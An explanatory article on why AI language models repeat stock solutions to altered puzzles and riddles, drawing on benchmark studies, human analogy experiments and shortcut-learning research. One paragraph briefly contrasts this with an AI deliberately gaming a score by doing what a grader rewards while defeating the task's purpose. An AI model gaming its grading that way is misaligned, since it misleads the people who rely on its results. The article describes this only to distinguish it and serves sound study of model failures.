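# Why AI systems misapply learned solutions to superficially similar situations

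## What it means to misapply a learned solution

An AI system misapplies a learned solution when it answers a new problem as if it were a similar one it can already solve, despite a difference that changes the right answer. Researchers have documented this failure mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text from very large collections of it and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Psychologists described a similar habit in people long before these models existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from psychology. The failure is hard to catch because the answer is usually fluent and orderly, and would be correct for the older problem.

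The failure has no settled name. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral et al., 2025) calls it "phantom recall", while *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) calls it "reasoning delirium". Both groups edited well-known puzzles so that the stock answer no longer fitted, and found models still giving the stock answer.

### The farmer and the large boat

A farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The puzzle goes back at least to Alcuin of York, who died in 804. Science News describes the solution, which takes seven crossings. The farmer takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and finally takes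 the goat over again.

If the boat can hold everything, the whole party can cross in one trip, and a system that answers with seven crossings has solved the old puzzle instead of the new one. International Policy Digest's *The ‘Artificial Stubbornness’ of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle* reports an exchange with this kind of error. The prompt described a boat 100 feet long and 10 feet wide and left out the one-item limit. ChatGPT still had the farmer take the goat over, return alone and then take the wolf, which are the first three crossings of the classic solution. The article doesn't name the model version, so the exchange is an illustration rather than a measurement.

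Malek and colleagues report a fuller answer to a similar puzzle. In the original, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg, with 20 kg of supplies, want to cross in a boat that carries 100 kg. In the altered version, the boat carries 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then said that the party could not cross all at once because the boat carries only 300 kg, and gave an answer of five crossings. The minimum with the small boat is nine, since only the two lightest people can share it and somebody has to bring it back after every trip but the last. The model therefore adapted the plan of shuttling back and forth to a boat that made shuttling unnecessary, rather than repeating a remembered number.

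### Source, target and the deciding condition

The classic puzzle is the *source problem*, the familiar problem for which the system learned a solution. The version with the large boat is the *target problem*, the new problem to which the system applies that solution. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of features that problems can share, based on whether they causally affect reaching the goal. A *surface feature*, such as wording, objects, topic or format, does not itself determine the right solution. For example, the farmer's plan would still work if a fox replaced the wolf. A *structural feature* is a relation between the parts of a problem that does determine which solution works, such as the size of the load relative to the boat.

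The *deciding condition* is the fact in the target problem that makes the learned solution right or wrong. In the farmer's problem, it is the capacity of the boat. Holyoak and Koh's term "structure-violating difference" means nearly the same thing. In their example, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak X-ray beams at it from different directions. This plan fails if only one X-ray source is available, however closely the rest of the story resembles the original.

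*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "structure" differently, to mean the form of the sentences. It discusses a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. (Friday is the horse.) In the paper's altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the answer is plain counting. The paper calls the two versions structurally identical, but by Holyoak and Koh's causal definition their structures differ, because the day of departure determines whether answering the question requires a trick.

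Reusing a solution involves *retrieval*, which recalls a learned solution for a new problem, and *mapping*, which matches the parts and relations of the source problem to those of the target. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds *evaluation*, in which the reasoner checks the resulting inferences, including whether they contradict what is stated in the target problem. In the large-boat example, retrieval supplies the ferry routine, and mapping pairs farmer with farmer and boat with boat. The one-item limit then carries over as what *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) calls a candidate inference, a supposed fact about the target that completes the pattern of the source. The stated size of the boat contradicts this inference, so evaluation should have rejected it. These terms describe what a solver must do, but a language model may have no separate internal step for any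 of them.

### A four-part test

Plenty of wrong answers have nothing to do with an earlier solution. Four conditions together pick out the ones that do:

1. The system can solve the source problem.
2. The target problem shares the source problem's surface features.
3. A deciding condition differs, so that the learned solution is no longer right.
4. The system gives the answer, or follows the procedure, that would fit the source problem.

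An investigator has to apply the test to each pair of problems separately. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to choose puzzles that models readily solve, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 63.9% of the 97 originals and 27.8% of the altered versions. These averages do not show how many of the altered puzzles it failed were ones it could solve in their original form.

A model can fail an altered puzzle without misapplying a learned solution. If it also fails the original, it may lack the method, and if it fails only the altered version, it may find that version harder. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) includes a wolf, goat and cabbage variant with a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that takes 5 kg off the load when held. The textbook solution no longer works, but the solver also has to coordinate five interacting constraints, so an error may show only that the puzzle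 is difficult. Difficulty is a less likely explanation when the edit makes the puzzle trivial. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of their trivial puzzles in new settings with the same logic. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore do much of the reasoning, and the familiar wording interfered with it. The comparison somewhat favors the rewritten versions, since the researchers kept one only if the model that wrote it could also solve it.

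Invented facts need more care, because misapplication can produce them. When International Policy Digest asked ChatGPT only how a farmer should transport a goat and a cabbage, the answer added a river and a wolf. A blogger at Global Nerdy received a seven-step ferry plan for a wolf, a goat and a burrito without having asked to cross anything. A fabricated citation or date can come from anywhere, but these details all belong to the source problem, which marks them as symptoms of misapplication.

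Misapplying a learned solution produces errors in a predictable direction, not random ones. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models 30 riddles along with altered versions that needed only a literal reading. Of the models' errors on the altered versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the tendency persisted into 2026, though none ran in an extended reasoning mode.

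Misapplying a learned solution differs from deliberately gaming a score. A system that games a score takes an action because the grader rewards it, even though the action defeats the purpose of the task, and its behaviour changes if the grading does. A system that gives seven crossings for a river puzzle that needs one is following the puzzle's wording, and no sensible grader would reward its answer. The two can overlap, since a system might learn a trick that fools one grader and repeat it where another grader would reject it.

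The test can miss a misapplied solution when an investigator looks only at final answers. One of Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. The original puzzle has 13 purple chameleons, and an argument about remainders after division by three proves that they can never all be the same colour. OpenAI's o1 answered the altered version correctly but misapplied the remainder argument, which shows only that an all-maroon ending is not ruled out.

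Some related terms describe broader patterns than a single wrong answer. *Negative transfer* is worse performance on a new task because of something learned on an earlier one. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the earlier learning must actively interfere, not just fail to help, so measuring negative transfer requires comparing the solver with one that never learned the earlier task. A *mental set*, or *Einstellung*, is the tendency to keep using a practised method when another would be better or when the method fails. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data because of a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. Learning shortcuts is one way a model comes to rely on surface features.

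### Where a model's solutions reside

A language model's abilities reside mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Pretraining on large bodies of text sets these numbers, and later training adjusts them. A famous puzzle appears on so many web pages that the weights can store its solution almost word for word. Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asking for the rest; models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly verbatim. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no relation) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). This reversal fits interference from a stored answer well and is hard to explain by the riddles' general difficulty.

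A model can also learn a solution from its prompt, by picking up a pattern from examples there and applying it without any change to its weights. The examples need not be about the task. In *Metaphor-Induced Algorithmic Steering* (2026), instructions that contained a metaphor steered coding models towards less efficient algorithms, because the models carried over a procedure that made sense in the metaphor's setting.

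The last place a learned solution can be stored is external memory. An agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools or in a simulated environment) may keep records of past tasks, called *stored experience*, and retrieve them for later tasks. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, in which an agent had to find a living thing. The agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and received a large penalty. An agent without memory solved the same task.

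Where a learned solution is stored affects how directly an investigator can test whether it caused an error. An investigator can delete a record from an agent's memory, or an example from a prompt, and run the task again to see whether the error disappears. No one can remove a single solution from a model's weights as cleanly, so claims about solutions stored there rest on less direct evidence.

### Misapplication and missed transfer

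A solver misapplies a solution when it uses it on a problem that looks like one it knows but has a different structure. The reverse error is *missed transfer*, in which the solver fails to use a solution it has on a problem that looks different but has the same structure. One of Malek and colleagues' rewritten puzzles replaces the chameleons with supporters of three football clubs. When supporters of two different clubs meet, they both switch to the third. A system that could solve the chameleon puzzle but not the football version would be showing missed transfer.

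Relying on appearance can cause both errors, missing real parallels and accepting false ones. In experiments on people, surface similarity largely determines which earlier cases come to mind, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This habit is often reasonable, because things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike. But it also means that a system that reuses old solutions more freely will miss fewer real parallels and accept more false ones. Testing the system on only one kind of problem therefore cannot show whether it has become better at telling the two apart.

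### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments on people can show which similarities remind them of an earlier solution, and so suggest what to look for in machines. Training experiments, in which researchers control the data a model learns from, can show that a particular regularity in the data causes the model to rely on a surface feature. Testing a model on an *altered problem*, a familiar problem edited so that its usual answer is no longer right, can show that the model still gives that answer.

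A *paired test* presents the same problem with and without the deciding condition and scores both answers together, which can show whether the model's answer depends on that condition. One measure from such tests is *selectivity*, which is how much more often a model chooses the constrained action when the constraint applies than when it does not. In a river-crossing puzzle, a model that always ferries one item at a time has a selectivity of zero, even though it is right whenever the boat can carry only one item.

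A *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, can show whether the model mentioned the deciding condition. Interventions on internal activity can show whether a given internal signal influenced the answer, and tests of agents with memory can show whether a specific stored record changed what the agent did. Incidents in deployed systems can show that the failure happens in real use and what harm it does, but they seldom come with the controlled comparison needed to isolate its cause.

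## Experiments on people: what they are reminded of and what they transfer

Psychologists usually study how people reuse solutions by giving them a source problem and then a target problem, and varying what the two have in common. They designed most of these experiments to explain why people miss useful parallels, so the results bear less directly on misapplication. But the experiments also show which features remind people of an old solution, and when people can notice that it does not fit.

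### The radiation problem

In the best-known target problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker made famous in the 1940s, a doctor must destroy a tumour that cannot be operated on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. Few people think unaided of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, which researchers call the convergence solution.

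In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether a story from another field would help. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. When students could reread the story and knew that it might help, 76% proposed at least a partial convergence solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story.

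Much of that success depended on the hint. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a recall test, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help found the convergence solution, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint. Both groups had recalled the fortress story about equally well, so the students without a hint knew the solution but failed to connect it with the new problem. When Gick and Holyoak dropped the irrelevant stories, 41% of the students who read the fortress story before the problem solved it without a hint, and another 35% solved it after getting one.

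Pedone et al. (2001) report that, across these experiments and a 1983 sequel, about 10% of people gave the analogous solution with no story, about 30% gave it with one, and roughly another 50% gave it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint made people significantly more likely to give the analogous solution. The original groups were small, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single target problem.

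Students who read the story also thought of fewer other solutions. In the experiment where they could reread it, they offered an average of 1.17, compared with 2.12 in the group without a story. Only 2% of them suggested shielding the healthy tissue or changing its sensitivity to the rays, compared with 28% of the other group. This did no harm because convergence works on the tumour, but a solution that did not work could also keep people from thinking of alternatives.

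In one experiment in the series, students transferred an unsuitable solution. Gick and Holyoak had 45 students solve the general's problem before the tumour problem. Many proposed sending small groups of soldiers down a single road, one after another, to regroup near the fortress. Rays cannot wait near a tumour in the same way, and spreading the doses over time would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Of the students who had sent the soldiers in succession, 42% suggested spreading out the rays, compared with 14% of the rest. The students had chosen their own first solutions, so some other difference between the groups might explain part of the gap. The earlier solution probably suggested the bad one, but the instructions told students to write down every idea, including any they might later reject, so it is unclear how many believed it would work.

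### Being reminded of a solution and being able to use it

Holyoak and Koh varied surface and structural features separately. Students read a story in which several weak beams, aimed from different directions, repaired a broken light bulb in a physics laboratory. The surface feature was the kind of beam, either a laser, which is much like an X-ray, or ultrasound. The structural feature was the reason for using several beams. In some versions a strong beam would have shattered the glass, just as strong rays would harm tissue, and in others no single machine was powerful enough.

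Before any hint, 69% of students solved the tumour problem if their story matched it in both the kind of beam (the surface feature) and the reason for using several beams (the structural feature). The rate fell to 38% when only the surface feature differed, 33% when only the structural feature differed and 13% when both did. After a hint, the kind of beam made almost no difference (68% for laser and 64% for ultrasound), but the reason for using several beams still mattered (78% for fragile glass and 54% for weak machines). The surface feature helped students recall the story but had almost no effect on whether they could use it.

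Brian Ross's experiments on probability problems come closer to misapplication. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports that in 1984 Ross taught people six principles of probability, each through its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. People then did better on a test problem when it shared a story line with the right principle than when its story line was new, and worse when it shared one with a wrong principle. This is not quite a measure of negative transfer, because everyone in the comparison had learned the principles. In 1989 Ross found that a shared story line strongly affected whether people thought of the earlier problem, but had little influence on whether they applied its principle correctly.

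### What people recall and what they judge sound

In most of these studies, people recalled earlier material while trying to solve a problem, and they may have dismissed whatever looked useless without mentioning it. Gentner and colleagues avoided this by asking only what came to mind. Students read a large set of short stories. About a week later, they read new stories and, for each one, wrote down any old story it reminded them of.

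One of the old stories was about Karla, a hawk. A hunter shoots at her with featherless arrows and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One new story kept the plot and changed the characters. A country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its neighbour the computers it wants, and receives a promise of peace. Another new story kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot. An eagle gives a hunter her feathers in return for a promise, and he later kills her with a bolt fitted with them. A reader who relied on Karla's story would wrongly expect the hunter to spare the eagle.

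Separate groups of students rated how sound each pair of stories was, meaning how well someone could predict events in one from events in the other. The second experiment gave these results:

| What the new story shared with the old one | Old stories recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters and events, but not plot | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events and plot, but not characters | 12% | 4.16 |
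| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

People were far more likely to recall a story when the characters were shared, and a shared plot made almost no difference. The pattern was reversed when they judged how sound the matches were. Across the story pairs, the correlation between soundness and recall was close to zero (0.008). People therefore recalled many stories that they themselves judged to be poor matches.

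Plot had some effect on recall in the first experiment. Students recalled 44% of the old stories when events and plot matched, and 25% when only events did. Similar characters had a larger effect, raising recall to 78% when events matched but the plot did not. In a third experiment, new stories that shared only their characters with the old ones still prompted more recall than true analogies did (17% against 7%). Gentner and colleagues used a recognition test to check whether people had failed to take in the plots. People could tell candidate matches apart by their relational structure, so they had stored the plots but did not use them much as cues.

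People were less discerning in a 1987 study by Stephen Reed. They sometimes rated a mathematical problem with a similar surface but the wrong structure as more useful than one with the right structure but a different surface. Gentner and colleagues suggest that Reed's participants may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a good mathematical analogy. If so, people must understand a field well enough to see which relations matter before they can reject a false parallel, and most readers understand a story about a hawk better than an algebra problem.

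### Structure-mapping theory

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, explains what makes a comparison valid. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is hot), from relations, which connect things (a planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes a planet to revolve around it. According to the theory, an analogy carries over relations and leaves most attributes behind. When we compare an atom to the solar system, we mean that electrons revolve around a nucleus, and we imply nothing about the temperature of the nucleus.

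*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes two constraints on such a comparison. One-to-one mapping means that each thing in the source matches at most one thing in the target. Parallel connectivity means that if two relations correspond, the things they connect must also correspond, in the same roles. People also prefer to carry over connected systems of relations rather than isolated facts, which Gentner calls systematicity.

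Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked people to compare the 1991 Gulf War with the Second World War, taking Saddam Hussein as Hitler. People disagreed about who President Bush corresponded to, but each person's matches were consistent. Those who chose Churchill matched the United States with wartime Britain, while those who chose Roosevelt matched it with the wartime United States. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people use the same alignment process to compare everyday things, such as two bicycles, as they do to draw analogies between distant fields.

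A comparison can be good overall by the theory's standards and still give the wrong answer. The classic river puzzle and the version with the large boat both have a farmer who rows, a wolf that would eat the goat and a goat that would eat the cabbage. Nearly all the relations match, but the answer depends on the one that differs, which is how the load compares with the boat's capacity.

### MAC/FAC: a cheap match, then a costly one

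Forbus and colleagues built a computer model called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen", to explain why people so often recall matches that they then judge unsound. Given a new description, called the probe, the model finds the best match in a pool of stored descriptions.

The MAC stage compares the probe with every item in the pool, so each comparison must take little computation. It represents each description by a content vector, a list of numbers recording how often each relation or attribute occurs. To compare two descriptions, the model takes the dot product of their vectors, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The vectors don't record who does what to whom, so "the wolf eats the goat" and "the goat eats the wolf" have the same vector. MAC passes on the highest-scoring item and any others that score within 10% of it.

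A simplified example with the farmer's puzzle shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the vectors count, in order, boats, crossings, threats of eating, loads that exceed a limit and loads that fit within it. The classic puzzle is then (1, 1, 2, 1, 0) and the version with the large boat is (1, 1, 2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 6. The pool might also contain a problem about a lift with room for everyone waiting, where the solution is a single trip. Its vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and its dot product with the large-boat version is only 1. MAC would keep the classic puzzle and drop the lift problem, even though the lift problem has the right solution.

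The FAC stage makes a much more expensive comparison between the probe and each of the few remaining items. It uses a program called the structure-mapping engine, which works in four steps:

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as two statements that one event causes another, and then pairs the events or objects that those statements connect.
2. It combines these local pairs into larger interpretations that obey the one-to-one and parallel-connectivity rules.
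3. It scores each interpretation. Each pair of statements adds a fraction of its own score to the pairs beneath it, so objects that belong to a large matching system score higher than objects that only look alike.
4. It carries candidate inferences over from the stored item to the probe.

In one of the paper's examples, Jack's robot repairs a car in one scene and Grant repairs a robot in another. Although the two robots look alike, the engine pairs Jack's robot with Grant, since both do the repairing, and the car with the robot Grant repairs.

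FAC can select only from the items that MAC passes on. If all of them resemble the probe only on the surface, FAC still selects the best match among them. Forbus and colleagues designed the model this way because people are often reminded of things that are only superficially similar. They also treat candidate inferences as conjectures that some other process must test. MAC/FAC therefore explains how an unsuitable solution comes to mind, but not how a person notices that it is unsuitable.

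The model reproduces the human pattern of mostly surface-based recall with an occasional true analogy. Forbus and colleagues report that it fits the evidence better than ARCS, a competing model. However, researchers write the descriptions for it in a formal notation, and so decide which facts to include. A person reading the river puzzle has to decide this alone, and may not notice that the size of the boat matters.

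### Luchins's water jars

People can also overuse a solution they have just practised. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 by asking people to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars, A, B and C, of different capacities. In the practice problems, the answer is always to fill jar B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves B − A − 2C. Luchins then gave people problems with a shorter solution. The table shows one problem of each kind.

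| A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Only the long method works for the goal of 100. Both methods work for the goal of 20, but most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while nearly everyone without the practice used a short one. The long method leaves 42 units when the goal is 25, so only the short one works. Many people who had practised the long method failed this kind of problem, even though it needs only one subtraction.

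All of this illustrates a mental set, but only the problem with a goal of 25 can produce misapplication in the strict sense, because only there does the learned solution fail. With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the long method wastes effort but still measures out the required 20 units. That method would have been wrong if the instructions had required the fewest possible pours. Whether a habit counts as misapplication therefore depends on the task's requirements, which investigators have to settle before counting errors.

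Even for the goal of 25, the usual failure rates include failures that are not misapplications. Someone who answers B − A − 2C has misapplied the method, but someone who tries it, gets 42 and gives up has noticed that it fails, even though the practice hindered them.

Pressure makes the habit stronger. Luchins told a class of schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, and had the experimenters remark on how slow they were. Of the 98 children, 95 failed the problem that the long method can't solve. Even without the pressure, 58% failed it, though it was easy. When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half of them used the simplest method on the remaining problems, so they could evidently find it once they had a reason to look.

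### Experts

Laura Novick's 1988 experiments, as Gentner and colleagues report them, suggest that expertise only partly protects people from these errors. Novick had expert and novice mathematicians study problems that either resembled a later target problem only on the surface or looked different but had the same structure. Both groups often began by recalling a problem that only looked similar, but the experts rejected it more quickly. The experts' advantage was more in checking what they had recalled than in recalling the right problem.

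Checking can also fail in experts. In a 2008 study, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players positions that contained a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the familiar win, strong players reported that they were looking for something better, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had.

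The familiar sequence does win the game, so the chess result, like the jar problem with a goal of 20, shows a mental set rather than strict misapplication. But the eye movements suggest how a set can hide a deciding condition. Once people have a first solution, they look at the features that support it and may overlook a fact that would rule it out. The players' reports also show that people can sincerely say they are looking for alternatives when they are hardly doing so.

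### Evidence that people do retrieve by structure

Some psychologists think these laboratory results underestimate how well people use analogies. Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that scientists used analogies often and productively. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar later asked people to produce their own analogies for a political question about government debt, and most of the analogies came from other fields and shared structure with the question. People who make up their own analogies can choose from plenty of familiar material, whereas participants in most experiments must recall one particular story they have recently read.

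These studies do not refute the laboratory findings, because they measure something different. An observer in a laboratory meeting can count the analogies scientists use, but not the useful ones that never occur to them. Most of the biologists' analogies also compared one piece of biology with another, so cases with similar structure often had similar surface features too. Dunbar's work still shows that people who know their material commonly retrieve analogies by their structure.

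Lucas Raynal, Evelyne Clément and Emmanuel Sander (2020) challenged the surface account. They tested whether a new story reminded people more of an earlier story that had the same structure but looked different, or of one that looked similar but had a different structure. People recalled the stories with the same structure more often, which reverses the result with Karla the hawk. The difference may depend on how readily readers grasp the structure. A familiar theme can cue recall, but someone reading an unfamiliar plot may have little except the characters to remind them of an earlier story. This explanation fits other research, mentioned by Forbus and colleagues, which found that shared higher-order relations help retrieval more when people have studied the original material intensively or are expert in the field.

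People can also retrieve a solution days after learning it. Holyoak and Koh tested students three to seven days after a class discussion of the tumour problem, which their textbook had also explained. Without any hint, 81% of them applied convergence to the broken light bulb problem, compared with 10% of students whose textbook left the tumour problem out. The two problems have much the same structure, but the lasers in one also resemble the X-rays in the other, so the result does not show that structural similarity alone was enough.

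Trying and failing to solve a problem can also make people more alert to a useful analogy, but it does not reliably do so. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people useful analogies after they had failed to solve a problem. Participants used the analogies without being told to, and solved more problems as a result. Gick and Holyoak had tried something similar with the tumour problem and found no benefit. Of the students who read the fortress story in the middle of their attempts, 35% solved the problem, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

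These studies show that people retrieve by more than appearance. Surface features have the most influence when people know little about the structure or have not thought about it much, which is also when they would find it hardest to reject a false match.

### What helps people transfer a solution

Comparing examples is the best-supported remedy. *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) proposed that people who compare two cases form a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. Participants read two convergence stories, such as the general's and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at once, and described what the stories had in common. They solved the tumour problem more often than people who had read only one convergence story. The better their descriptions captured the principle, the more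 likely they were to succeed.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing two examples from that of reading them. Before any hint, 47% of students who had compared two convergence stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of those who had read and summarised the same stories without comparing them. After a hint, the rates were 68% and 74% respectively. Comparing the stories helped students notice their connection to the problem, but did not help them use it once they knew of it.

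The benefit of comparing stories was easily lost. When Catrambone and Holyoak put a half-hour questionnaire for another experiment between the stories and the tumour problem, only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it unprompted, about the rate expected with no story. After a week the figure was 7%. In later experiments, students did transfer the solution after a week and in a different setting, but this required three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed them to the relevant parts, and a slight rewording of the tumour problem to bring out what it shared with the stories.

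Comparison also helps with practical skills. In *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003), novices who compared two negotiation cases did markedly better than novices who studied the same cases separately. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) found that drawing out a common structure from examples also helps people recall past events that share it. Varied practice can help too. Schoolchildren who solved jar-type problems that needed different procedures were more likely to form a general solution than those who used one procedure throughout.

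These results mainly concern people who would otherwise have missed a parallel. Convergence is always a good answer to the tumour problem, so a student who applied it to everything would have scored perfectly. To show that comparison also prevents misapplication, an experiment would have to include a similar-looking problem on which convergence fails, such as one in which the doctor has only one source of rays. Comparison might help here, because people whose schema includes why a solution works can also use it to tell when the solution will fail. But if the schema leaves out a condition the solution depends on, people could apply the solution more widely without checking whether it fits.

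### What carries over to AI models

The human results suggest several tests for models. If wording cues an old solution, a model should make fewer mistakes on an altered puzzle when it is rewritten in an unfamiliar setting, and Malek and colleagues found that this happens. If recalling a solution and judging it are separate abilities, a model might give the stock answer to a puzzle and still identify the deciding condition when asked about it directly. The chess result is a reason for caution when a model writes that it has considered alternatives. People also fall for altered riddles, so a model's error on one does not by itself show that the failure is specific to machines.

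People and language models may make similar errors through different mechanisms. MAC/FAC assumes a pool of separate stored descriptions, and the people in Gentner and colleagues' experiments could write down the particular story that came to mind. A language model's weights contain no such store of separate episodes. Training on each new text adjusts the same weights that earlier texts shaped. When the model receives a river puzzle, it calculates from the words of the prompt how likely each continuation is, without looking up a record of an earlier puzzle.

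Saying that a model "retrieves" the seven-crossing solution from its weights is therefore partly a figure of speech. But Fascendini and colleagues found that models can reproduce some riddles almost word for word, so at least some texts leave a recoverable trace. Holyoak and Koh's account of human memory is easier to apply to a network than MAC/FAC is. They propose that each feature a problem shares with a stored situation adds a little activation, until the total is enough to bring that situation to mind. A network also combines many weak cues, though together they may favour a type of answer instead of one remembered case. MAC/FAC is a much closer match for agents that keep stored experience outside the model, since they have separate records and often search them by similarity.

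Models and experimental participants also differ in how they learned the source problem. Gick and Holyoak's students read the fortress story once, whereas a model's training data may contain the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle thousands of times, nearly always with the same answer. Luchins's experiments are a better comparison because his participants practiced repeatedly. The comparison is still loose, because they formed their habit from a handful of problems in one session, while training permanently changes a model's weights.

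Hints also work differently for students and models. Telling a student to think about the fortress story leaves the tumour problem unchanged, so a jump in success shows that the student knew the solution but had not thought of it. Adding a hint to a model's prompt changes the input from which it computes the whole answer. If "check the size of the boat" corrects the error, the model can use the boat's size when prompted to. This does not show whether, without the hint, the model had failed to process the size or had processed it but given the familiar wording more weight.

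## Training experiments: how models come to rely on surface features

Familiar wording may outweigh a fact such as the size of the boat because the wording was nearly always enough to predict the answer during training. To test this idea, researchers find or create a pattern in the training data, then test the model on examples that break it. They check whether the model follows the pattern or the rule they intended it to learn.

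### Why training favours cheap cues

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss over the training data. The loss on one item, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0.01 nats when that probability is 0.99 and 4.61 nats when it is 0.01.

In a hypothetical training set of 100 items that all read like riddles, 99 have answers that depend on a trick. The other item contains a detail that makes the plain reading right. A model that ignores this detail and always assigns "trick" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of (99 × 0.01005 + 4.605) ÷ 100, or 0.056 nats per item. Since the loss can't fall below zero, learning to use the detail could reduce it by at most 0.056 nats per item. If half the training items lacked the trick, a model that ignored the detail could do no better than assign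 a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. Learning to use the detail could then reduce the loss by about 12 times as much.

Training on the exception does counteract the habit of answering "trick". Each item raises or lowers the model's score for "trick" in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct value, which is 1 for an ordinary item and 0 for the exception. When the model gives "trick" a probability of 0.99 on every item, the 99 ordinary items each raise the score by 0.01 and the exception lowers it by 0.99, so the changes cancel. After that, the model can improve only by telling the exception apart, which takes more computation than recognising the style of a riddle.

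If half the items people give the same model lack the trick, its average loss rises to 2.31 nats, about 41 times the training figure, and it is right half the time. Its training score looked good because such items were rare in the training data.

This calculation puts an upper limit on what a model can gain from learning the condition, but it doesn't show that the model will fail to learn it. A large model that trains on many exceptions may well learn the condition even though the gain is only 0.056 nats.

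### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They noted related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggested that all learning systems may share the tendency. A student who passes an exam by memorising past answers takes a similar shortcut.

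In the riddle example, the shortcut predicts slightly less well than the full rule. Networks can also prefer a simple feature when a more complex one would predict the answer equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with data in which every feature predicted the answer perfectly. Some of the images, for instance, combined a handwritten digit, the simple feature, with a photograph, the complex one. The networks still classified perfectly after the researchers scrambled the complex features across the test examples, but did no better than guessing when only the simplest feature was scrambled. The result held across several network designs.

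These experiments used specially built data because "simple" is hard to define for natural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody has a comparable definition for a large language model reading a puzzle. If the bias does apply to such models, training one only on the classic river puzzle would do little to make it use the boat's capacity, because the words "wolf", "goat" and "cabbage" already predict the answer.

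### Embers of autoregression

Language models also favour the familiar because they learn by predicting the next word of mostly human-written text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should still affect how models perform on other tasks. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.) They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in text, even on tasks with one exact answer, where frequency should not matter.

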